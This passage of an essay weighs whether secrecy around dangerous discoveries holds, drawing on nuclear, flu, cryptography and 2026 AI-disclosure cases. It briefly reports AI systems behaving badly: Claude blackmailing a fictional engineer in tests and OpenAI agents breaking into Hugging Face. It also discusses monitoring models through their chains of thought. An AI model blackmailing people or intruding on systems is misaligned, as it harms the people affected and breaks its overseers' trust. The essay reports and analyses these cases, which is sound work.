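In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, in California, tried to find out how much protection the missing details gave. In the Nth Country Experiment, it asked young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. Three took part, two at a time. When they wanted to test a component, they described the test on paper and Livermore's experts calculated the result. The physicists rejected the simpler type of bomb used at Hiroshima because it looked too easy to impress anyone. By 1967, after about three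 person-years of work, they had a plutonium implosion design that the laboratory considered credible.

This is the best evidence for the claim that controls fail once the principles are public. Two decades after the Smyth Report left out implosion, physicists could work out the method from library sources. Unlike the designers of 1943, they knew that such a bomb was possible, and Livermore gave them reliable results for any test they described. They did not build a bomb or have to obtain plutonium.

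Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, interviewed about 50 people, most of them designers at the American weapons laboratories, and drew almost the opposite conclusion. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argued that explicit knowledge had never been enough to make the weapons. Designers relied on computer programs that only approximated an explosion, and they learned from older colleagues and from tests when to trust the results. Machinists and explosives workers had skills of their own. If a generation passed without anyone designing or testing weapons, this tacit knowledge might die with the people who had it, and nuclear weapons would in a sense have been uninvented. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that reinventing the weapons would be easier than inventing them, because people would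 know that they had once worked.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The Livermore physicists showed that outsiders can work out a crude design, while MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote mostly about what it takes to turn a design into a reliable weapon. The British and Soviet programmes suggest that this second step takes years, though we can't tell from them how much of the delay came from lacking skill rather than uranium, factories or money.

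A later American failure shows the role of skill more clearly. Around 2000 the government began refurbishing a submarine warhead that contained a material code-named Fogbank. It had kept few records of how workers made Fogbank in the 1980s, and nearly all of those workers had left. Production problems delayed the first refurbished warhead by about a year and cost $69 million. Engineers eventually found that the original process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, which modern purification removed. The original workers had not recorded the impurity's role because they didn't know about it.

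### Lasers and a greased thread

MacKenzie and Spinardi took much of their theory from the British sociologist Harry Collins, who had studied a case that involved no state secrecy. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that is fairly cheap to build, and British laboratories wanted their own. Collins visited them to see how the knowledge spread, and reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that nobody had succeeded from written sources alone. Every group with a working laser had been in contact with people who already had one. Advice from a middleman who had never built one did not help.

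One obstacle was that the laser wouldn't work if the leads between two parts of the circuit were too long. Early builders didn't know that lead length mattered, so no author would have thought to mention it in a paper. Those who copied the layout of a working laser got the length right by accident, but someone who arranged the same parts more conveniently on a bench could fail for months.

Collins later described a measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings after it is struck. A group in Moscow had reported very high values, and Western laboratories failed to match them for about 20 years. Physicists in Glasgow succeeded in 1999, after Russian colleagues came to work with them. The crystal hung from a thread that needed a trace of grease, which one of the Russians applied by running the thread across his nose.

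These studies show that a published method can be of little use to competent people, which supports the second claim. They are weaker evidence on whether anyone can protect such knowledge, because it spread quickly enough once people visited each other. Some of the scientists Collins studied did try to guard their lead by answering visitors' questions truthfully but volunteering nothing. Visitors who didn't know what to ask left without the knowledge they needed.

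### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the animals usually used to model human flu. H5N1 had rarely passed between humans, but it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta that September, and both teams submitted papers.

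In December a board of outside experts that advises the American government on biosecurity recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but remove the methods and the list of mutations. The published papers would still report that the virus could become transmissible between mammals, but only people with a legitimate need would learn how. The government asked the journals to comply, and the editors agreed to do so if the government could set up a way to get the details to those people.

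Nobody managed to build a system for sharing the details of flu research only with people who needed them. Those people included vaccine makers, other flu researchers, and public health laboratories across Asia and the Middle East that watched for dangerous mutations in local birds. Officials would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries, and trust all of them not to pass on a few pages. American export rules exempted research that was open to everyone, so a paper sent only to a chosen list could lose the exemption. It was also unclear whether the government could keep such a paper confidential under freedom-of-information law. Countries that had supplied virus samples would have resented being left off the list.

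A meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the American board reviewed revised manuscripts, which made it clearer that Fouchier's virus had not killed ferrets that caught it through the air. The board also heard more about the value of the data for surveillance. It then voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the main findings of Fouchier's. The Dutch government still required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper abroad. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June.

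The redaction therefore lasted about six months and failed without any leak or rediscovery. Reviewers, editors and board members had all seen the full text and, as far as anyone knows, kept it to themselves. The board had withheld the recipe from everybody else, but had no way to give it to the defenders the research was meant to help. AI developers who want to share a dangerous method only with other laboratories would have an easier job, because they would have far fewer recipients to choose.

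The harm the published recipe could do depends on who can follow it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, who have studied bioweapons programmes through interviews with former participants, found that new teams struggled to reproduce the work from written procedures. When the Soviet Union moved anthrax production to a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, the staff had the procedures from an older military site but still needed specialists from other sites and several years of adaptation. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and university-trained scientists, yet its attempts to spread anthrax in 1993 killed nobody. It turned to a chemical weapon, sarin, and killed people in 1994 and 1995.

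This research suggests that the flu papers were of little use to amateurs and most useful to trained virologists, who would fall in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". The research is biased towards programmes that ended or that investigators exposed, because those are the ones whose members scholars can interview. It is also becoming dated, because commercial suppliers now sell kits and services for some of the steps that used to require skill.

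### Two mathematical secrets

Cryptography offers the closest comparison to an algorithmic secret that fits in three sentences, because using a cryptographic idea takes no special materials and very little practice. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key first. In January 1970 James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in an internal paper that this was unnecessary in theory, but he had no practical method. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had joined GCHQ weeks earlier, heard about the problem and solved it in an evening.

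His solution was nearly the same as RSA, the system that three academics at MIT devised in 1977. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers, $p$ and $q$, and publishes the product $n$ with another number $e$. A sender turns a message $m$ into

$$c = m^e \bmod n$$

where "mod $n$" means the remainder after dividing by $n$. The receiver recovers $m$ as $c^d \bmod n$, choosing $d$ so that $ed$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $(p-1)(q-1)$. With $p=3$, $q=11$ and $e=3$, $d$ is 7. The message 4 becomes $64 \bmod 33 = 31$, and $31^7 \bmod 33$ is 4 again. Anyone who can split $n$ into its primes can calculate $d$, which is easy for 33 and, so far as the public knows, infeasible for a number of 600 digits.

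GCHQ kept the idea secret and made no practical use of it at the time. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the principle of public-key cryptography in 1976. The MIT group found its method the following April, ending GCHQ's monopoly on it about three and a half years after Cocks's discovery. None of them knew about GCHQ's work, which the agency kept secret for 24 years, until December 1997. Unlike the developers who followed OpenAI's o1, the academics did not already know that it could be done.

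The second secret lasted much longer. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the American Data Encryption Standard, or DES. Its designers found an attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, that worked on many ciphers of the kind. A cipher of this type mixes the data with a secret key by an operation written $\oplus$, which compares two strings of bits and marks where they differ. If an attacker encrypts two chosen messages, $x$ and $x'$, the key $k$ cancels out of the difference:

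$$(x \oplus k) \oplus (x' \oplus k) = x \oplus x'$$

The attacker can therefore follow the difference through a step of the cipher without knowing the key, and can compare enough pairs to work out which keys would make the observed differences likely.

IBM's team knew this by 1974 and strengthened DES against it. After talks with the US National Security Agency (NSA), IBM agreed not to publish the attack or the reasons for its design choices. The NSA feared that the method would help others break ciphers and that the United States would lose its advantage. Outsiders noticed that the tables inside DES looked oddly specific, and many suspected the NSA of planting a weakness. Two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published the attack in 1990. They found that DES resisted it unusually well and that small changes to the tables made the cipher much weaker. In 1994, Don Coppersmith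 of IBM confirmed that the team had known about the attack and designed DES to resist it.

One secret lasted four years and the other 16, and the number of capable people looking seems to have mattered more than the difficulty of the idea. Both secrets were principles, and no one leaked anything important about either. Diffie, Hellman and a Californian student, Ralph Merkle, were all looking for a way to avoid sharing keys in advance, a problem that any large computer network would soon have. Differential cryptanalysis seems almost obvious once explained, but fewer academics in those years were attacking ciphers, and each needed to come up with the right kind of attack.

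### The disclosures of December 2026

RSA and its main alternative, elliptic-curve cryptography, both depend on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. In August 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American standards for civilian cryptography, issued replacements called post-quantum standards. Two of them are based on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

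On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results from an unreleased Claude model. They include a quantum method that could beat earlier ones on very large versions of certain lattice problems. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers found that at the sizes NIST uses, the method would take far more computing power than the best known attacks, which are already impractical. Before releasing the work for anyone to check, Anthropic showed it to the panel and the government, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*.

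Two days later, the White House's cyber office, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies named no company, algorithm or method. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies urged everyone to move to the new standards as soon as possible.

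The official statements did not quite agree. The joint statement said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" (CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*). Both could be true of an attack that takes a lot of resources now and is likely to take fewer later. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but it referred only to results that Anthropic had reported, which sound more like the published lattice papers than the undisclosed findings. NIST also plans to retire older algorithms sooner, though Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* notes that it gave no new dates.

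Anthropic and OpenAI cleared up part of the confusion in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect the post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies said they would not publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses.

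Within a week, Anthropic published a theoretical weakness that nobody can exploit and withheld one that affects systems in use. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework would support this choice if the replacement takes time to install. But the withheld result is a principle, or close to one, and the government had just publicly revealed that it exists.

Outsiders began narrowing down the secret within two days. The NSA's guidance for classified systems lists algorithms to remove, without saying that anyone has broken them, and allows larger versions of RSA as a stopgap. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected the guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's list that the secret might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, said a reliable source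 had told him that one such curve was "broken", which to cryptographers can mean just that an attack is faster than trying every key. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. He told his followers that it was "a big deal" and that he couldn't give all the details, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI.

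None of this is confirmed. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they spoke before the companies' second statement. But if Valsorda is right, a mathematician with a strong AI model now knows which problem to try.

Two companies reached the findings separately in recent months, so a third with a similar model might soon do the same. The defenders' schedule can be compared with how long the earlier secrets lasted. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. American agencies have until the end of 2030 to protect the keys of their most important systems, until the end of 2031 for digital signatures, and until 2035 for most of the rest.

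- If the secret lasts four months, like o1's, it will be out in April 2027, probably before even the two companies have finished.
- If it lasts as long as Cocks's method, it will be out in mid-2030, a few months before the first federal deadline.
- Only a secret as durable as differential cryptanalysis would outlast the whole programme.

The migration comes too late for some data, because spies already store encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it one day, and changing the cipher doesn't protect copies they have already made. Thieves could also steal the attack from the companies that found it, a risk CBS News raised in view of the AI companies' recent security failures.

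The NSA asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). It apparently wanted to prevent more such discoveries, but had not commented by 6 December. In their statement, the companies defended such testing by arguing that adversaries would make similar discoveries anyway. Soghoian suggested the NSA might have known about the weaknesses all along. There is no evidence for that, but it is a fair question given that GCHQ stayed silent for 24 years and IBM for 20.

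### How long the secrets lasted

| What people hid | How long it held | Why it held or failed |
|---|---|---|
| Spare neutrons from fission (Szilard, 1939) | About six weeks | Joliot's team found them too and published |
| Graphite's low absorption of neutrons (1940) | About five years, until the Smyth Report | Few laboratories were looking, and the German measurement misled |
| The plutonium bomb's engineering (1945) | Lost to the Soviet Union before the first test | Fuchs passed it on, and a copy still took four years because uranium and plants were short |
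| Implosion, left out of the Smyth Report | Livermore's physicists recovered a design within about 20 years | They had public physics and knew that a bomb was possible |
| Methods in the H5N1 papers (2011) | About six months | Nobody could share them with defenders alone, so the advisers changed their minds |
| Public-key cryptography (Cocks, 1973) | About three and a half years | Academics were working on the same problem |
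| Differential cryptanalysis (IBM, 1974) | 16 years | Few outsiders attacked ciphers, and nobody announced that an attack existed |
| Weaknesses found by Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) | Still withheld on 6 December 2026 | Too early to tell, though the public knows they exist |

People cite nuclear weapons more often than any other case in favour of secrecy, but it is the case that transfers worst to AI. A stolen bomb design is useless without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large and conspicuous plants can make. Mark and Scher compare AI chips to that fissile material. The comparison has some force, because chips are scarce and only a few factories can make the best ones. But companies sell chips by the million for ordinary purposes and rent them out by the hour. The number of chips needed for a given result also falls roughly threefold each year as methods improve, on the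 estimates given earlier, whereas physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb. A chip shortage may therefore keep a newcomer from reaching the frontier for a long time, but may only briefly delay them in matching last year's results.

Software also spreads differently from laboratory skill. Each British group had to build its own laser and could get the wiring wrong. Everyone who downloaded Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software, got a working copy with the comparable details already right. Machinists who shape plutonium can't copy their skill this way. Some of an AI team's skill is also hard to put into software, particularly its knowledge of running the largest clusters, and that part does resemble the bomb-makers' knowledge.

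Even lost skill should be quicker to recover in AI, at least at small scale, because a team training a small model sees the loss after every step and can try again the same day. Weapons designers might wait months for a test that gives them a handful of numbers.

Cryptography is the better guide to how long an algorithmic secret might last if it is short enough to remember. Secrets in that field lasted from less than four years to 16, but the 16-year case dates from when cryptography was a small academic subject. Many thousands of people now work on AI, and several companies are looking for much the same improvements, with their models beginning to help in the search.

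## What does secrecy cost?

While a method stays secret, other people have to do without it. Rivals lose time, which is usually what the developer wants. But secrecy also hinders people trying to judge whether a system is safe, researchers outside the companies, and sometimes the company itself. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework leaves out most of these effects.

### Can outsiders check a company's claims?

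Scientists publish their methods partly so that others can repeat the work and find the mistakes. AI companies often base their safety claims on tests that only they could run, on models whose training they won't describe. Even published safety research gets little checking. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. He classified the papers alone, and because the sample was so small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28% within the statistical margin.

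Developers reply that a few trusted outsiders can do the checking in confidence and give the public a verdict without revealing anything to competitors. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to take on embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with much the same access as its staff. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

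However, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, reported that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. They worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One idea was to have employees watch the evaluators work, and another was to stop evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

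Anthropic answered that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It normally redacted confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

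Anthropic and OpenAI later agreed terms with experienced evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's 15 October agreement with METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. OpenAI signed with METR and three others a month later. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

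| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk staff, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Control over findings | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable |
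| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones, which METR can question in public | OpenAI can request them, even for evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo can explain how they affect the report |

Apollo also can't publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. At Anthropic, evaluators on the lowest of three tiers still need approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks.

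An evaluator may hold back even when nobody can veto its report. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. According to Reuters, they stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

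Employees may become cautious too. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

Better access wouldn't settle whether a model is safe. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (NPR, 2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood says it is very hard to use a test to learn much about settings the testers didn't try. Readers therefore need to know how evaluators tested a model as well as what they concluded, but the company may want to redact some details of the tests.

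### Safety research behind closed doors

When a laboratory keeps a safety method secret, other laboratories must deploy models without it or spend months rediscovering it. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had recently left OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that the company had not published most of its safety work and should release more of it.

Companies probably leave many results unpublished because a paper takes weeks to write and many results are small. But they may also have commercial reasons to keep quiet. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which Claude tried to blackmail a fictional engineer, and many news stories treated this as a scandal about Claude. A rival that ran similar tests and said nothing would have avoided the bad press. Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that some self-driving car companies guard crash data because they see safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

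One defence of keeping safety research secret is that a company invests more in safety if it can keep the results to itself and sell a safer product. This argument holds for everyday reliability, because a customer whose agent deletes the wrong files will look for another supplier. It is weak for catastrophes, because most of the people harmed would not be customers, and no customer has much reason to pay to protect them.

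Companies have a better defence for keeping a safety method secret when it also makes models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as a way to make AI follow human wishes, but it also helped turn text predictors into chatbots that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use.

In April 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote a post asking whether researchers should publish work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what calculations a trained network performs. The hope is that people could use this work to inspect a model for dangerous goals or deception, but some worry that understanding how a network works could also help people improve it.

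This had already happened on a small scale. Anthropic researchers had described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. In December 2022 a group led from Stanford used that ability as a test while designing H3, an alternative to the transformer. A small hybrid of H3 and a transformer predicted text slightly better than a plain transformer. Ideas from H3 went into a later design, Mamba, which some companies now combine with transformer layers.

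Hobbhahn and Chan thought there was no general answer. They suggested publishing widely when a result seemed unlikely to help capabilities, and otherwise showing it first to a few trusted people. People who favour openness reply that interpretability needs newcomers and critics, and that private circulation provides few of either. H3 doesn't settle the matter, because it shows that interpretability can help people design better models, but most of the work behind it came from research unrelated to safety.

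Laboratories could also share safety methods only with one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has arranged an agreement among its members to exchange information about risks. The full text isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how much members must share. This kind of arrangement would give a safeguard to the companies that most need it, but would exclude independent researchers who might find its flaws.

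### Universities and the concentration of power

Supporters of openness also worry about who will control advanced AI. If a few companies have the best methods and use them to build systems that find even better ones, outsiders may lose both the ability to compete and the knowledge they need to object. Stanford's transparency index found that companies answered only about a quarter of its questions on how they make their models.

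Mathematicians have already felt some of these effects. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a joint statement that grew out of a workshop, warns that hiring and funding may come to favour AI for its own sake and disadvantage researchers who lack access to it or object to the companies that control it. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that a mathematicians' group that advises OpenAI fears a "two-tier system" in which laboratories get ahead of everyone else.

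In *Getting Access*, the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit relays hearsay that a small group of American theorists was arranging preferred access to the leading AI companies' models and computers. He also says a recent physics workshop limited some panels to academics because participants feared that people connected with the companies would take their ideas and develop them with better models.

Publishing methods would only partly fix this. A rich company can use a recipe written for 16,000 GPUs, but a university with eight can't. Bostrom's worry about close races also applies, because a published method may add competitors without adding much public control. But many of the innovations Barnett counted needed only a single server, and university researchers could probably contribute more such ideas if they knew what the leading models looked like. Access to the models and computing time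 would help them at least as much as papers would.

### Does secrecy weaken the secret-keeper?

Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who had run a laboratory that worked on missile warheads, argued in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989) that secrecy gradually damages the organisations that use it. The title comes from a remark by Niels Bohr, who thought openness was a democracy's best weapon. In Kantrowitz's view, a secret programme loses the outside critics who would catch its mistakes, and insiders learn to use secrecy to hide failures and win arguments. He treated the Manhattan Project as an exception because it was short and its staff were under the pressure of war.

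Sceptics point out that the NSA, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and many defence contractors have worked in secret for decades without any obvious decline. This is also weak evidence, because their growing budgets might have hidden a decline and secrecy makes waste harder to see. Both sides can agree that secrecy has drawbacks, but they disagree about whether those drawbacks keep growing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory's rivals work 10% more slowly because they can't read its papers. If secrecy slows the laboratory itself by a steady 4%, it gains 6% of a year every year and is about seven months further ahead after a decade. Now suppose its own slowdown starts at zero and grows by two percentage points a year. After $t$ years, the gain in years is

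$$0.10\,t - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.02)\,t^2$$

This gain peaks at three months in year five and is gone by year ten. Secrecy would still make sense for a three-year project but would be a mistake for a permanent institution.

Frontier developers have kept most of their methods secret for only about three years, so their record can't show which case applies. They also get some criticism that a weapons laboratory doesn't, since customers soon complain or leave if a model is bad at programming. The kind of decay Kantrowitz described would probably appear first in work that customers can't judge, which includes much safety work.

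### Telling people how far AI has come

The public and governments may need to know how quickly AI is improving even if they never learn the methods. In July 2023 Paul Christiano, who then ran a research organisation that tested models for dangerous abilities, argued that sharing such information reduces risk even though it may attract investment. He meant test tasks, results, honest accounts of what language models do well and badly, and details of how to build agents from them, provided those details were only small improvements.

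Christiano reasoned that if people underestimate existing models, unused ability builds up until somebody notices, investment surges, and progress that could have been gradual happens suddenly. He also preferred progress to come from agents that work in readable steps rather than from larger models, because people can follow what such agents are doing. Governments also can't respond to a danger they haven't seen.

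One objection is that publicity brings money and talent sooner, which leaves less time for safety research. Christiano accepted that it might speed up development now, but expected slower growth later to cancel part of the effect, though nobody knows how much. His point about readable steps has weakened since 2023, because techniques such as recurrent depth move some of a model's reasoning out of the text. The argument about warning governments doesn't depend on that point.

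### OpenAI's perplexity figures

Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, is a practical test of Christiano's position. Log-perplexity is the average next-token loss that developers try to lower in pretraining. Perplexity is $e$ raised to that loss, assuming natural logarithms. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens.

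| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 | Similar to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, by Microsoft's account |
| A later OpenAI model | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Solving open problems in mathematics |
| Pachocki's forecast | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but he expects further large changes |

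Pachocki accepted the harm to OpenAI's competitive position because he wants developers to agree on a level that none of them will cross until they can monitor their models better, for example with a successor to reading chains of thought. Such an agreement requires numbers that other companies can see.

Rivals can learn from the figures that 0.76 is possible, but not how to achieve it. OpenAI therefore gave outsiders a record of its pretraining progress since GPT-3.5 while revealing only a fairly small part of its secret.

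But log-perplexity has several faults as a measure of progress. Pachocki noted that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its log-perplexity. Mowshowitz doubts that the lower figure caused the breakthrough in mathematics, since most things about the models were improving at once. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes only from how the company measured it, and the held-out text was small.

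Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one tokenizer splits the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, proposed reporting bits per byte, which removes the difference:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{log-perplexity} \times \text{tokens}}{\ln 2 \times \text{bytes}}$$

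Both models get about 0.29.

Another difficulty is that nobody knows how low the loss can go. It can't reach zero, because some text is unpredictable. If the minimum is 0.50, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23% of the avoidable loss. If the minimum is 0.65, the same step removes 55%. A limit of 0.70 could be strict or lax, and developers would have to agree on it without knowing which.

Microsoft could compare its results directly with OpenAI's because both companies use the same tokenizer and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test text. Wider checking would be harder because the text comes from OpenAI's private code. If OpenAI published it, later models could train on it and get misleadingly good scores. An evaluator trusted by several companies could hold the text and run the test for all of them.

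Anthropic had not released comparable figures when Mowshowitz wrote, soon after OpenAI's post. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, suspects that the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic contains them, though he has no inside information. He argues that OpenAI's disclosure shows the numbers can't be very commercially sensitive. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic may be holding back for legal reasons, because it has just sold shares to the public and has to be careful about what it says until 14 December.

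### Proofs that mathematicians couldn't read

OpenAI has been less open about some of its models' discoveries. On 21 September, it said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that one internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems and that the company was discussing how best to tell mathematicians. The advisory group, AGMAI, surveyed the field and got over 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use, and to release responsibly any significant results they do get.

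Some of OpenAI's critics thought it was releasing too much. On 6 October the company put 722 manuscripts online at once. The next day the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called this "a demonstration of power" rather than of scholarship (AHM, 2026).

Then on 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. This time it gave the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. OpenAI published two other results in full the same day. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that mathematicians at a London meeting three days later complained that such secrecy makes errors more likely and can create an illusion of progress.

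According to OpenAI, quoted in Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), the model wrote the Yang–Mills proof on 9 September. The company waited for a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Meanwhile, two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ethan Sussman, were publicly posting their own attempts. For 47 days, neither they nor anyone else working on the problem could know that OpenAI had a proof.

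There were reasons for caution. OpenAI had published a Lean version of its earlier proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, and a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that it didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thought the Lean version was probably a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's. An unchecked proof of more than 1,000 pages could also waste a lot of experts' time. The committee compared its role to that of moderators who check papers before posting them online. Woit's readers objected that moderators don't advertise a paper's conclusions while holding it back.

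On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied and published the Lean code, which was about a million lines long. They still withheld the written proof, which they did not claim to fully understand, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, called the result a "very important milestone". Woit disagreed in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. He pointed out that the official statement excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless it comes with further properties, which OpenAI had not shown. He could make that specific objection only after seeing what the model had proved.

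Woit adds that within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into readable proofs of their own. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he reports that the committee gave in to the criticism and released the rest about a month after the announcement. OpenAI never claimed that the proof was dangerous, so secrecy protected nobody from misuse. Secrecy gave the committee time to check the proof, but in the meantime OpenAI's description of the result circulated and nobody outside could test it.

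### A disclosure ladder

Navaie proposes a "disclosure ladder", a way to withhold dangerous or commercially valuable material while still letting others check a safety claim.

| Level | What researchers release |
|---|---|
| 0: Public | Code, data where the law allows, the testing software and overall results |
| 1: Public with redactions | The same, without sensitive prompts, weights or details of attacks, and with a recorded reason |
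| 2: Controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who try to replicate or break the result |
| 3: Delayed release | The existence of the result and the reason for waiting now, and the rest once the risk has fallen |

The aim is to separate evidence that a claim is true from the capability behind it. Navaie compares this with drug companies, which publish trial plans and side effects but not how they make the drug. A committee with at least one outside member would approve each restriction. It would have to state who might misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access could reduce it, which level applies, and when to reconsider. The members would sign a public log, and anyone could ask for a second review. That would make it harder to use safety as a pretext for secrecy, which Crootof, Whittlestone and Ovadya all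 raised as a suspicion.

A lab can publish evidence of a result without revealing how to reproduce it, as OpenAI did when it reported perplexity figures without the method behind them. This is harder in other cases. When a lab announces a system but delays its release, competitors still learn that it works, which after o1 may have been much of what they needed. A paper claiming that a safeguard resists attack has to describe the attacks, or readers can't judge how hard the researchers tried to break it. In mathematics the proof is the evidence, so once the committee had published the Lean code, other people's AI agents could reconstruct the explanation it was holding back.

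The comparison with drugs also leaves out what regulators see. Drug companies can keep manufacturing details from the public partly because they must give them to regulators in confidence, and patents protect the drug itself. An AI evaluator may need similar details. For instance, knowing whether a model does much of its reasoning in loops that leave no text helps an evaluator judge whether people can monitor the model by reading its chain of thought. That depends on the architecture, which a competitor would also like to know. Controlled access on Navaie's ladder would let a vetted evaluator see the architecture, but Anthropic keeps it from METR, even on the highest of its three tiers.

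## Could governments restrict AI publication?

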